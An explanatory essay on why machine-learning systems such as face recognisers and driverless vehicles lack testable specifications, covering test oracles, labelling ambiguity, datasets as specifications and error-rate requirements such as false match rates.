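# Testing machine-learning systems that lack a testable specification: face recognition and driverless vehicles

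## What a testable specification is, and what machine learning has instead

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking whether it does what it should. The check depends on a *specification*, a statement of what the system must do that is precise enough for a tester to derive tests from it and check their results. Someone could write such a statement for much ordinary software, even where nobody has. Machine-learning systems are harder to specify this precisely. A face recognition system is supposed to identify the person in a picture, and a driverless vehicle is supposed to drive safely. These requirements are easy to understand, but a tester cannot work out from them which tests to run or, in many cases, whether the system passed.

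### A program with a full specification

Few tasks are specified as precisely as sorting a list of numbers. The output is correct if each number is no smaller than the one before it and the list contains exactly the numbers in the input, each the same number of times. A tester can write test cases directly from this specification. Given 3, 1, 2, 3, the program should return 1, 2, 3, 3, and any two testers will agree that any other output is a fault.

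A *test oracle* is any means of deciding whether the output of a test is correct. For the sorting program, it might be the expected list, written down beforehand, or a few lines of code that check the two conditions. The code is more useful because it works for every list, so a computer can generate a million random lists overnight and check all the results. It needs to check both conditions, because a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy the ordering condition. A check of the order alone is a *partial oracle*, which can expose some wrong outputs but cannot confirm that an output is right.

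*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, formalises this with a hypothetical oracle G, the "ground truth", which always gives the right verdict. A real oracle D is *sound* if everything it accepts is correct (D(a) ⇒ G(a)) and *complete* if it accepts everything that is correct (G(a) ⇒ D(a)). The ordering check is complete but not sound, because it accepts every properly sorted list but also some wrong outputs. Machine learning practitioners use "ground truth" more loosely, for the answer they treat as correct in a test. This is usually a label supplied by people or taken from records, so unlike G it can be wrong.

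### The oracle problem

The term "test oracle" goes back to a 1978 paper by the computer scientist William Howden. In a 1981 text, which the tester Michael Bolton quotes on the website DevelopSense, Howden wrote that testing requires an oracle, meaning some external mechanism for checking output. He allowed that it might be a table, a hand calculation, a simulation or even an informal description of the design.

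Elaine Weyuker, writing in 1982, called programs without an oracle "non-testable". Many programs fall into this group because people write them to find answers they do not know. The difficulty of deciding whether an output is correct without a practical, reliable oracle is now known as the *oracle problem*. Some testing is still possible because, as Weyuker also observed, a tester can often tell that a result is wrong without knowing the right one. Bolton gives the example of the cosine function, whose values lie between −1 and 1. A program that returns 4.2 has a fault, whatever the true cosine is.

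Another option is a pseudo-oracle, a second program that a different team writes for the same task. If the two programs disagree, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because independent implementations can contain the same error (Marijan and Gotlieb, *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, 2022).

Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by the kind of oracle they dealt with. The largest group, 317, concerned *specified* oracles, which check a program against a formal specification. Another 245 concerned *derived* oracles, which draw on other sources, such as an earlier version of the program, a pseudo-oracle, the documentation, or a metamorphic relation (a relation that must hold between the outputs for two or more related inputs if the system is correct). A further 76 concerned *implicit* oracles, which rely on general knowledge that applies to nearly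 any program, such as the fact that a crash is almost always a fault. The remaining 56 covered cases where no automated oracle is available and a *human* has to judge the output. Research on human oracles mostly tries to reduce this labour.

All of these miss some faults, and several can miss a face recogniser returning the wrong name. *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) notes that a comparison with recorded behaviour cannot reveal a fault already present when the recording was made, and that watching for crashes misses semantic errors that do not cause one. The recogniser does not crash, and last month's version may have returned the same wrong name. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) adds a kind of oracle that the older survey did not cover, in which a large language model judges the output using what it learned in training. Just over half of the studies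 it reviews reach a verdict without a specification. Such an oracle can be convenient, but anyone who disputes its verdict has no specification to check it against.

### How the two systems get their behaviour

A programmer who writes a sorting routine starts from a rule and turns it into code. In machine learning, developers instead collect examples, typically inputs labelled with the desired outputs, and choose a model structure, which is a large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A training algorithm then gradually changes the parameters so that the model's outputs come closer to the labels, but nobody writes down the resulting rule. Marijan and Gotlieb contrast code that people build deductively with behaviour that training infers from data, and conclude that a fault may lie in the data as well as in the code.

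They also put much weight on randomness, by which they mean that a learned system may give different outputs for the same input, or change as it takes in new data. Some systems do this, but it seems the smaller problem. A face recogniser with fixed parameters will ordinarily give the same result for the same two pictures, and the tester still has no written rule to check the result against.

Most current face recognisers follow the same steps. One component finds the face in the image, crops it and straightens it. A neural network then converts the crop into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. The developers have trained this network on many pictures of many people so that vectors from the same person lie close together and vectors from different people lie far apart. To compare two images with vectors **a** and **b**, the system computes a similarity score, often the cosine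 of the angle between them:

s = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

The score s is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. If s reaches a threshold t, which somebody has to choose, the system treats the two images as showing the same person. To find a name, it compares the new image with every image in a database and returns the best match, or no match if every score is below t.

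*Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) describes an in-vehicle system for driverless vehicles with subsystems for perception, planning and control. The *perception component* turns signals from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser light) into objects and positions, such as a cyclist 20 metres ahead on the right. Planning estimates where those objects will go and picks a path and a speed. Control converts the path into steering, braking and acceleration. Learned models can do the perception and planning, while control can use conventional algorithms. Some developers instead train a single network that goes from the sensor signals to a path, or straight to steering and braking. When the subsystems are separate, a tester can check the list of objects apart from the decision to brake, but a single network may offer nothing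 to check between the camera image and the car's movement.

### What the tester has to work from

*Datamorphic Testing* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2018), a technical report from Oxford Brookes University, collects typical requirement statements for such systems. Face recognition software finds each person in a picture and "identifies who the person is" by searching a stored collection of faces. A driverless vehicle reads its sensors and cameras, recognises road conditions and traffic, predicts where pedestrians and other vehicles will move, and "controls a vehicle's motion without input from a human driver".

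Zhu and colleagues call these statements neither testable nor verifiable. They consider a specification testable, whether formal or informal, if engineers can generate test cases from it and check the results against it objectively. A plain English statement can meet this standard. For example, a competent engineer can refine "Put the list in ascending order" into the two conditions above without inventing anything. But they claim that nobody can refine the face recognition statement in this way to the level of detail that testing needs.

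A tester working from the original sentence would have to decide what the software should return for somebody who is not in the database, whether a picture taken from behind counts, and which of three people in a picture is "the person". The sentence doesn't settle any of these questions, so each answer would be a new decision. When Zhu and colleagues describe their own method, they define facial recognition differently, as determining whether an image portrays somebody in a database of known persons. This definition requires a yes-or-no answer, whereas the earlier statement required an identity. A system that always returned "yes" for enrolled people but never named them correctly could pass tests for the later definition and fail every test for the earlier one.

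Bridging this gap takes, in their words, "significant creative efforts." The effort produces an *intermediate specification*, a checkable requirement that sits between the vague statement of purpose and the tests and covers part of what the statement means.

Zhu and colleagues reviewed the established approaches to testing without a specification and found problems with all of them. Testers of ordinary programs often measure how much of the code their tests exercise, but a neural network has no branches of the relevant kind. Random inputs work well when a program takes numbers, but random pixels do not make a face. Experienced testers look for mistakes that programmers commonly make, such as missing the last element of a list, but there was no comparable catalogue of mistakes in training. Their conclusion that existing methods "cannot be applied" is too sweeping, since they adapt one of those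 methods themselves, but later attempts at substitutes support much of it. Marijan and Gotlieb discuss *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's neurons that a set of tests activates. Testers can easily reach full coverage, and the network may still fail on trivially altered inputs. Any coverage measure shows how thoroughly a system has been exercised, not whether its outputs were right.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) took a similar view in its guidelines on testing AI-based systems, which named the oracle problem as the main challenge (ISO, 2020). A newer document gives requirements and guidance for applying ISO's general software testing standards to AI (ISO, 2025). *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) still describes the oracle problem as a central challenge for machine-learning components.

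### What fails in a standard quality model

Kuwajima and colleagues asked how much of conventional quality measurement still works without a requirements specification. They examined SQuaRE, a widely used family of ISO standards that divides software quality into characteristics such as reliability, security and portability, and assigns measures to each. Most of the measures are simple ratios of things an engineer can count. The researchers checked whether 366 of these quantities would be affected by each of four features of machine-learning models: missing requirements, missing design specifications, lack of robustness and lack of transparency. Of the 1,464 combinations, they judged 20 to be affected, eight of them by missing requirements.

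| Quantity that engineers can no longer count | Quality it helps to measure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Functions tested in different operating environments | Adaptability | Stated operating conditions |
| Data items with a required range of values | Accuracy of data | Stated operating conditions |
| Distinct contexts of use that the product must cover | Context completeness | Stated operating conditions |
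| Additional contexts in which people might use the product | Flexibility | Stated operating conditions |
| Incorrect functions | Functional correctness | Precise definition of the desired behaviour |
| Functions missing or incorrect for a given purpose | Functional appropriateness | Precise definition of the desired behaviour |
| Functions that give similar results to the previous product | Replaceability | Precise definition of the desired behaviour |
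| Data values that are outliers | Accuracy of data | Precise definition of the desired behaviour |

The 20 affected quantities are under 1.4 per cent of the 1,464, but they include both of those used to measure functional correctness, the part of the standard that deals with whether the software gives right answers. The measure is X = 1 − A/B, where A is the number of incorrect functions and B is the number of functions considered. Suppose an emergency braking system has to detect pedestrians. Pedestrians vary in age, and some carry bags or umbrellas, so detecting them could count as one function or many. If the system fails only on people with umbrellas and pedestrian detection is a single function, X is 1 − 1/1 = 0. If an engineer divides it into ten functions, one for each of ten sorts of pedestrian, X for the same vehicle is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9.

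Most of the unaffected quantities concern things such as speed or compatibility, which can be measured without knowing the right answer. The count also depends on the researchers' judgement, which is sometimes generous. They mark all 22 security quantities as unaffected, although elsewhere they warn that tiny, deliberate changes to an image can fool a recogniser and threaten a vehicle's safety.

### Three gaps

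"Lack of a specification" can mean that a tester is missing any of three different things, and a remedy for one often does not help with the others.

The two sorting conditions determine what the program should return for any list of numbers, but a machine-learning system may lack a single expected output. In face recognition, the expected name for a photograph is available only if somebody knows who is in it. The similarity score has no correct value, since no one can say that two pictures of the same woman should score 0.83. In driving, several responses to a situation may be acceptable, so even a complete record of the scene does not determine a single expected output.

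A testable specification defines the inputs a program must handle, and machine-learning systems usually lack such a definition. A sorting program accepts any finite list of numbers. Testers can't try all of these infinitely many lists, but they can divide them into sensible classes, such as empty lists, lists with repeats and lists already in order, and try some of each. The pictures a face recogniser must handle depend on its use. Zhu and colleagues propose adding glasses to a photograph to make a new test, but remark that this makes no sense for automated passport control, where travellers have to take off anything that obscures the face. For vehicles, the industry uses the term *operational design domain* for the stated conditions (roads, weather, speeds, times) in which the vehicle is meant to drive itself, but Kuwajima and colleagues found no standard way of defining one. Machine-learning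 developers usually collect data without defining the set of inputs, then use one part for training and the other for testing. The test data therefore resemble the training data, but nobody knows how closely either resembles what the system will meet in operation.

Learned models have no agreed pass mark. A sorting program fails if it sorts one list wrongly, but a learned model will nearly always get something wrong. Kuwajima and colleagues observe that 100 per cent accuracy on test data is hard to reach and that each further improvement takes more effort than the last. A single error therefore does not settle whether the model has failed, and somebody must decide how many errors, and of which kinds, are tolerable. The AI Standards Hub's summary of the 2020 ISO guidelines includes the difficulty of specifying acceptance criteria among their subjects.

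Ten thousand passport photographs with reliable names attached close the first of these gaps, but only for those photographs. The tester still doesn't know whether they are the right photographs, or whether thirty mistakes would be too many. Kuwajima and colleagues sketch what a fuller requirement might look like for a component that tells pedestrians from vehicles. In their example, 40 per cent of the test images come from fine days, 30 per cent from fine nights, 20 per cent from rainy days and 10 per cent from rainy nights, and each condition has a required performance. The model must classify 90 per cent of pedestrians correctly by day and 85 per cent by night. An engineer could test against that requirement, but the percentages are only illustrative, and no one could derive 85 rather than 95 from the instruction "drive safely".

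## Why "recognise the person" and "drive safely" have no objective test oracle

A test oracle is objective if any two competent testers who apply it to the same output reach the same verdict, as they would when checking that a list is sorted. "Recognise the person" and "drive safely" have no such oracle, for partly different reasons. Some of the concepts are unclear, nobody can list all the inputs, some situations have several acceptable answers, and the right answer may depend on where and why people use the system. Both requirements can also be met only at some rate, so a single failure does not show that a system falls short of them.

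### What counts as a pedestrian

A driverless vehicle must not hit pedestrians, so a tester of its perception component needs to know what a pedestrian is. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aerospace, rail and car industries, considers Merriam-Webster's definition, "a person going on foot". That leaves out wheelchair users, whom the vehicle must not hit either, so the paper replaces "pedestrian" with "person" in the requirement. The new word captures the intent but is also ambiguous, and looking it up leads only to "human", so replacing one undefined word with another never produces a precise definition.

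Delseny and colleagues concede in a footnote that the requirement in the wheelchair case may have been invalid, not only ambiguous. A team can correct an invalid requirement once somebody notices the mistake, but here the correction creates a new problem because "person" also covers cyclists. A vehicle has to tell cyclists from people on foot because cyclists move faster and use different parts of the road.

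The white paper acknowledges that any definition outside mathematics has this weakness, but argues that machine learning suffers more because of the "semantic gap" between the concept in the requirement and the data that the system receives. People may disagree about what makes someone an employee, but a payroll program receives a record in which somebody has already decided who is an employee. A perception component receives an array of brightness values and has to derive the label "human" from them.

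Someone pushing a bicycle is going on foot, and is therefore a pedestrian by the dictionary definition. *Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, Scholz et al., 2024) describes what happens when annotators, the people who label images, have to distinguish pedestrians from riders. The usual rule is that people who walk or stand are pedestrians and people who ride are riders. A cyclist sitting on the saddle at a red light is doing none of these, so a common extra rule makes anyone with at least one foot on the ground a pedestrian. In some photographs nobody can see whether the foot touches the ground. The annotation guide could include a rule for hidden feet too, but no finite set of rules covers every case, and annotators start to forget the rules as the guide gets longer.

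A statue is not a person under any of these definitions, but in a photograph it can look like someone standing still. *MOTChallenge* (2020), a benchmark for tracking people in video, classes "static people or representations" as distractors, which a system may find or miss without penalty. It also classes people who are sitting or lying down as distractors, whereas the labelling company Scale includes sitting adults and children under "pedestrian". Neither choice is wrong for its purpose, but a tester cannot work out from either what a vehicle should do. The vehicle can drive past a statue on a plinth but should stop for one that has fallen into the road.

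*nuScenes* (2020), a driving dataset, has 23 classes of object. For the object detection task, *nuScenes* merged similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000 annotations, which left ten. Construction workers and police officers became "pedestrian", but wheelchair users became "void", so a detector could miss every wheelchair user without lowering its score. Rarity alone does not explain the difference, because *data card nuScenes*, a summary of the dataset, lists 503 annotations of wheelchairs and 727 of police officers, both far below the threshold. Somebody judged that police officers were similar enough to other pedestrians and that wheelchair users were not, even though the original label for wheelchairs is "human.pedestrian.wheelchair".

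Schwirten and colleagues also put a number on unclear cases. Several annotators say whether an object is a human being, answering "yes", "no" or "?" if they cannot tell. If n people answer, the ambiguity α of the object is

α = 1 − (1 − n_?/n) × 2 × |n_yes/(n − n_?) − 1/2|

or 1 if everybody answers "?". A unanimous "yes" gives 0 and an even split gives 1. Six "yes", two "no" and two "?" give 1 − 0.8 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.6. The researchers applied the measure to a set of European street scenes, using a model to predict how annotators would have answered. When they removed highly ambiguous objects from the test data, both of the pedestrian detectors they compared scored better on every measure. A tester might welcome this as a cleaner oracle. But the objects removed were disproportionately people partly hidden behind something, and a vehicle still has to avoid them.

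Using machine learning does not by itself rule out a test oracle. People use it for tasks they can't specify, such as pedestrian detection, but they also use it when they can specify the result and need help finding a good way to achieve it. For example, developers can train a controller to balance a pole on a moving cart, with the exact requirement that the pole stay within 12 degrees of upright for a given time. Researchers have also trained neural networks to replace a table of scores in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The table took up about two gigabytes and the networks only a few megabytes. Every entry in the table is an expected output, so a tester can compare a network's output with it. Other researchers have proved some properties of the networks mathematically.

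### "The same person" is clearer

The central concept is much less problematic in face recognition, because whether two ordinary photographs show the same person is a fact that doesn't depend on how the faces look.

A face recognition system that accepts a picture of one identical twin as the other has made an error, even if the twins' mother could not tell the pictures apart. A tester who was there when the photographs were taken, or who has reliable records, knows which twin each one shows, although the pixels may not contain enough information to tell. The system may therefore be unable to meet the requirement, but the tester can still judge whether its answer is correct.

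Photographs taken decades apart raise a different difficulty. Family records can establish that a girl of six and a woman of forty-six are the same person when their faces cannot, but whether the system *must* match them depends on its purpose. A passport gate rarely has to, because passports expire, but a system used to find a child who went missing forty years ago does.

An image blended from two people shows no single person to identify. Software can combine two portraits into one that resembles both, and a fraudster might put the result in a passport so that two people can travel on it. A system that matches the image to both people has found a real resemblance, but border officers would want it to reject the image. That requirement does not follow from the instruction to recognise the person, so somebody has to add a rule about manipulated images and decide how much retouching makes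 an image manipulated.

### Unlisted inputs and changing contexts

Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed a verification expert at a car manufacturer for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, their study of labelling errors in car perception. On the problem of open inputs, the expert said that some scenarios are unknown and that "we cannot write explicit guidelines for them because they are unknown".

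An unforeseen input can also leave a tester unable to say whether the system's output is correct. Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025), in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, give the example of a pedestrian's reflection. If the labelling guide does not mention reflections, each annotator has to decide whether a reflection in a shop window counts as a pedestrian. A face on a poster raises the same problem for face recognition, though the system's operator can often keep such inputs out. A passport gate, for example, has fixed lighting and a marked place to stand. The operator of a driverless vehicle can choose its roads and keep it off them in snow, but cannot control what runs out from between two parked cars.

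Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, work with an older formula from requirements engineering, the discipline of finding out and writing down what a system should do:

D, S ⊨ R

Here R is what people want to be true in the world, for example that the vehicle does not hit pedestrians. S is what the machine must do, and D is what the developers assume about its surroundings. The formula means that R follows if D holds and the machine does S. For a learned system, S is only partly written down and D is often implicit. The researchers generated simulated crossings for an automatic braking system with a learned pedestrian detector, varying the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction. The vehicle failed to brake properly for some children, for some people crossing from left to right, and in some bad weather.

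Extreme fog is harder to judge. If the vehicle is meant to drive in such fog, hitting a pedestrian there is a valid failure. If it is not, the collision shows that D was violated, and Bennaceur and colleagues would call the failure spurious. They filter the simulated scenarios with a condition that defines which are admissible, but people have to write that condition, and a developer could narrow it afterwards to exclude an embarrassing failure.

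The correct behaviour depends on context, even when the input is ordinary. Stopping is right at an occupied crossing but dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway. In face recognition, context changes what the system should do with a doubtful resemblance, though not who the person is. A detective may want to see twenty possible matches, while a phone's owner wants it to stay locked unless the match is very good.

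Deciding which objects matter can greatly change a test result. On the road data, one detector in *nuScenes* had an average precision of only 1 per cent for bicycles. This measure combines how many of the real objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right. When the researchers counted only bicycles on roads and pavements, the score rose to 30 per cent. They suspected that the excluded bicycles were mostly parked and partly hidden. Whether those bicycles should count depends on whether the vehicle needs to detect them, which cannot be determined from the dataset.

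Critics may object that ordinary software has vague requirements too. Nobody can derive tests directly from "the website should be easy to use", yet people build and test websites. Christian Kästner, a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, builds on this point to argue that machine learning is itself a kind of requirements engineering. On this view, a trained model resembles a specification that developers have extracted from data. El-Soufi and Fleischmann (2020) restate the idea in their seminar slides, *SE4AI Requirements and Risks*, saying that if the implementation is correct but the result is wrong, the model could be the wrong one. Evaluating a model is then more a matter of *validation* (checking whether its behaviour is what people need) than of *verification* (checking whether a program meets its written specification).

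Kästner is right that vague requirements are nothing new and that engineers have methods for dealing with them. But making a requirement precise has a different effect in machine learning. When a bank replaces "treat late payments fairly" with a fee of £12 after 14 days, a programmer can put the rule into the code, and a tester can check the code against it. A team that adopts the one-foot rule for pedestrians must relabel its images and retrain its detector, and the new model may still not follow the rule. Nor can anyone tell which rule it follows by reading the model. Calling the model a specification therefore does not give the tester a separate document to compare it with.

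### A fact about a face, a choice about a manoeuvre

The two examples differ most when the tester knows everything relevant. The name of the person in an ordinary photograph is a fact, even if the tester does not know it. If the photographer has correctly labelled the picture "Maria Rossi", for example, that label can serve as an oracle, and any other name is wrong. Some design choices remain, such as what to return for a stranger or how to rank the runners-up in a list of candidates, but they do not change who is in the picture.

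Suppose a driverless car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road, with another car approaching some way off. The tester knows every position, speed and road marking exactly, and even what the cyclist intends to do. The driverless car could stay behind the cyclist until the other car has passed, slow down early and leave a larger gap, or overtake at once if there is enough room. A careful driver might do any of these. More information would rule out some manoeuvres, but it would not reduce the rest to one expected output.

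A task can have many acceptable outputs and still have an oracle. There may be thousands of ways to colour a map so that no neighbouring countries share a colour, and a few lines of code can check any of them. Driving has no agreed rule for deciding which manoeuvres are acceptable. The room a car should leave when overtaking a cyclist depends on speed, wind, the cyclist's steadiness and how long the car would otherwise wait, and people judging the same manoeuvre may weigh these differently. The British legal standard of a "careful and competent" human driver gives a level of safety to compare with, but it does not list the manoeuvres such a driver would accept.

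An oracle that accepts every drive without a collision is easy to automate, but it is neither sound nor complete as Barr and colleagues define those terms. It accepts a car that overtakes on a blind bend and happens to meet nobody. If it counts any contact as a collision, it also rejects a car that stops properly at a red light and is hit from behind. Comparing the vehicle with a recording of a human driver is also unreliable, because the vehicle can differ from the recording without making an error. If the human waited behind a cyclist, for example, that does not make a safe overtaking manoeuvre wrong.

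The distance to a cyclist has a correct value, which a tester can measure with better instruments than the vehicle's own. A tester can therefore check parts of the perception component's output much as one checks a face recogniser. The expected output is missing mainly when the vehicle has to choose what to do.

Even when testers can clearly judge each output right or wrong, they may not be able to tell whether the system as a whole meets its requirement. Suppose a face recogniser is required to have an error rate of at most one in 1,000 comparisons. If errors occur independently and the true rate is exactly one in 1,000, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 comparisons is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, so one error is weak evidence that the system fails the requirement. A system with twice that error rate, one in 500, still has a 14 per cent chance of making no errors in the same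 test.

A crash does not refute a claimed crash rate either. Yet if a vehicle runs over a clearly visible pedestrian in daylight, few people would accept that nothing needs fixing because the crash rate is still within its limit. "Drive safely" seems to require both that crash rates stay within a limit and that certain failures never happen, but it does not list those failures.

### Whether the data can be the specification

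If nobody can write down what a pedestrian is, a million labelled images might serve as the specification instead. Delseny and colleagues argue that the dataset may sometimes be the only means of specifying the intended function, and that developers should treat it as part of the specification, with the same demands for correctness, completeness and consistency. In *Oracle Issues in Machine Learning and Where to Find Them*, Liem and Panichella (2020) note that one could even argue there is no oracle problem during training and evaluation, since the dataset contains the desired output for every input. The problem returns as soon as the system receives new inputs.

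Wrong labels are a problem for the stronger claim that the data are the specification. If the labels defined correct behaviour, none of them could be wrong. But people who work with such data do correct labels, and to do so they must rely on some other idea of what is right.

Liem and Panichella looked for faulty labels in ImageNet, a large collection of internet pictures that researchers have long used to compare image classifiers. They ran four well-known classifiers on 50,000 validation images. For 2,269 of these, or 4.5 per cent, none of the four put the official label among its five best guesses. They reasoned that a label may be wrong if several good classifiers consistently reject it. The true share of wrong labels could be lower than 4.5 per cent, because some of these images may just be hard, or higher, because classifiers trained on the same mistakes can agree with a wrong label.

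They also searched the 1,000 class names for overlaps. "Laptop" and "notebook" are separate classes, as are "tub" and "bathtub", so a classifier can be marked wrong for choosing a synonym. The search also paired "corn" with "acorn", so somebody has to check its results. Other labels are more incomplete than wrong. Seca (2021), in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning*, asks what a model should answer when a picture shows a bucket of oranges but the dataset allows only one label. Both "bucket" and "oranges" are correct, and the choice between them is subjective.

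Faces have fewer such ambiguities, but a clerk can attach the wrong name to a photograph. If a recogniser then correctly reports a mismatch, the test counts that result as an error. Testers can correct the label by finding out who is in the picture, which is possible in principle because the question has a factual answer.

Even if every label in a dataset is correct, two models can match them all and still give different answers for the next photograph, and the dataset does not determine which is right. Datasets also tend to cover some conditions less well than others. A research engineer told Saeeda and colleagues that most datasets show sunny conditions and that models perform poorly in rain or at night. On the night scenes in *nuScenes*, one lidar-based detector scored 36 per cent lower than on the whole validation set, and two camera-based detectors scored 55 and 58 per cent lower. Night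 scenes contained few objects, and people found poorly visible ones harder to label, so some of the drop may come from the labels, but the dataset alone cannot show how much.

A third difficulty is that a model can learn accidental regularities in the data instead of the intended distinction, even if every label is right and no condition is missing. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) recounts a case from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when developers trained models on chest scans of Covid patients and a common set of scans from people without the disease. The second set came from children, so the models learned to tell adults from children rather than the sick from the healthy. If developers split such data into training and test sets, the test set has the same flaw and the model passes.

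Those labels were all correct, but a doctor would spot the mistake at once, knowing what the model was for. A face recogniser could go wrong in a similar way if each person's pictures all had the same background. A tester could look for this by changing the background and checking that the name stays the same, but would think of that check because they know backgrounds should not matter, a requirement the dataset does not contain.

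### What car perception teams report

Interviews with people who build these systems suggest that the difficulties also arise in practice. In *RE for AI in Practice*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) held 19 interviews with 20 people from six companies and four research organisations in Europe about *annotation requirements*, the instructions that tell annotators what to label and how. One quality expert with 18 years' experience said it was "impossible to define unambiguous annotation requirements", because images themselves are ambiguous. A data scientist said that guidelines could not be both concise and detailed enough to cover everything. Teams were unsure, for instance, whether a construction worker counted as a pedestrian. *nuScenes* has a rule for this case, but another company's dataset need not use the same one.

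Companies write these requirements down, often with version control and reference to industry standards. But one interviewee called the process mostly ad hoc and said the requirements evolved as the data came in. Teams often discovered a gap only when annotators reached an image the instructions did not cover. They then changed the instructions mid-project, so earlier and later labels followed different rules unless somebody corrected the earlier ones. Supervisors sometimes changed a label because they interpreted the instructions differently from the annotator. A tester who treats the finished labels as ground truth inherits these decisions, usually without a record of them.

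The study of labelling errors sorts what the interviewees described into 18 types, including missing attributes, wrong classes and ambiguous instructions. The researchers began with 64 codes and dropped those that came up three times or fewer. This is a sensible way to find common problems, but it may discard rare ones, which can matter a great deal for safety. The study lists the same participants as *RE for AI in Practice*, so the two papers do not independently confirm each other.

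*Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (Saeeda and Abraham, 2026) draws on a later set of 16 interviews with people at 13 automotive companies and three research institutes. It applies the idea of technical debt, the future work created by today's shortcuts, to requirements that teams leave incomplete or out of date. When developers extend a system from detecting objects to predicting where those objects will go, they need new requirements for how far ahead it should predict and how much uncertainty is tolerable. Saeeda and Abraham found that such expectations often stayed implicit, which left testers without acceptance criteria. Retraining also caused what they call *semantic drift*, in which the written requirements no longer match what the system does. Outside rules also change. An engineering manager said that teams once had to consider only the safety tests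 of Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for consumers, but that tests were now being adjusted country by country.

The same researcher led all three studies, and the interviews show what people in the industry find difficult but don't measure how many defects or accidents result. They do show that missing requirements are a practical problem for experienced teams. Peng and colleagues, a group that includes some of the same researchers, propose a template with separate entries for standard cases, edge cases and exceptions. In a preliminary evaluation, they check it against an automotive case and the 18 error types. Every annotator could look up what to do about a reflection in a shop window in a completed template, but only if the people who filled it in had thought of reflections.

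## Replacing "recognise the person" with error rates

A tester who has photographs with reliable names can count how often a face recogniser gets the person wrong. The usual substitute for "recognise the person" is therefore a limit on each kind of error under stated conditions. This intermediate specification does not define what it means to recognise somebody, but two testers who run the same system on the same labelled images should get the same count.

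### Two errors and one threshold

A recogniser accepts a pair of images as showing the same person if their similarity score s reaches the threshold t. The *false match rate* (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system accepts. The *false non-match rate* (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between images of the same person that it rejects.

FMR(t) = (different-person pairs with s ≥ t) / (all different-person pairs)

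FNMR(t) = (same-person pairs with s < t) / (all same-person pairs)

Raising the threshold t never increases the false match rate and never reduces the false non-match rate. If two strangers score 0.65 and two pictures of the same woman score 0.62, no threshold gets both pairs right. Neither rate means much by itself, since a system that rejects every pair never makes a false match. A usable requirement therefore fixes one rate and limits the other. In *Face Recognition*, a talk about the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) face tests, Grother (2026) tracks one company's products from 2017 to 2026 by their false non-match rate at a false match rate of one in a million.

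The score has no meaning outside the product that computes it. NIST, in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), warns that scores are not probabilities and that a threshold may hold for only one version of one algorithm. Grother gives the example of two photographs of John Lennon taken some years apart. A 2025 algorithm scored them 0.41, a strong match because fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would score that high. A 2014 algorithm gave them a higher score, 0.56, but the match failed because about one in 500 pairs of strangers would score that high on its scale.

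Buyers can overlook this. Computer Weekly reported that Essex Police intended to set their street cameras "at 0.6 or above" because that setting gave false positive rates that were even across demographic groups. But the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, had established this for software from NEC, and Essex had chosen software from Corsight.

### One claimed identity or a list of thousands

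At a passport gate, the system checks a claimed identity by comparing the traveller's face with the photograph in the passport. This is one comparison, and the two rates above describe it. A camera that looks for wanted people has to compare each face with everyone on a watchlist. For such searches the tester needs a *false alert rate*, the share of searches for people who are not on the list that nevertheless return somebody, and a *hit rate*, the share of searches for people who are on it that return the right person. (The formal names are false positive and true positive identification rate.)

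If the false match rate is f and the watchlist holds N faces, a passer-by who is not on it escapes a false alert only if all N comparisons come out correctly. If the comparisons are independent, the false alert rate is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ ≈ Nf, when Nf is small.

With f at one in a million and 10,000 faces on the list, the chance of a false alert for each passer-by is just under 1 per cent. Out of 50,000 passers-by, roughly 500 would set off a false alert. Suppose that 20 people in the same crowd are on the list and the system finds 18 of them. Even with such a low f, only about 3.5 per cent of its alerts would be right.

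The formula can also give the false match rate the software must achieve to keep false alerts at a tolerable level. The College of Policing suggests a false alert rate below 1 in 1,000 in most operations, according to the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). With a watchlist of 10,000 faces, that requires a false match rate below one in ten million, and still permits up to 50 false alerts in the crowd of 50,000. Good systems do better than this. In the laboratory's earlier test, the NEC software falsely matched about 1 person in 6,000 against a list of 10,000, Computer Weekly reported, which implies a false match rate near one in 60 million.

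But the independence assumption can fail. NIST notes that some developers adjust each score based on the other faces in the database, and others use a fast index instead of making all N comparisons. With some of these designs, the false alert rate hardly rises as the database grows. Testers therefore can't rely on pairwise results to predict how a search will behave, and have to test the search as well.

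### The same sentence at a gate and in a street

A passport gate and a street camera both "recognise people", but a sensible error limit for one may be useless for the other. Nearly everyone at the gate is using their own passport. If the false non-match rate is 1 per cent, 500 of 50,000 honest travellers have to see an officer, which inconveniences them and adds staffing costs. An impostor gets only one comparison, so a false match rate of one in a million gives good protection against someone using a randomly chosen passport, but less against someone who chooses a passport because they resemble its holder.

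Almost nobody in the street is on the watchlist, so false alerts dominate and affect innocent passers-by. NIST likewise contrasts boarding an aircraft, where a false match might let a stowaway on, with a watchlist at a football stadium, where a false match might lead to action against a bystander.

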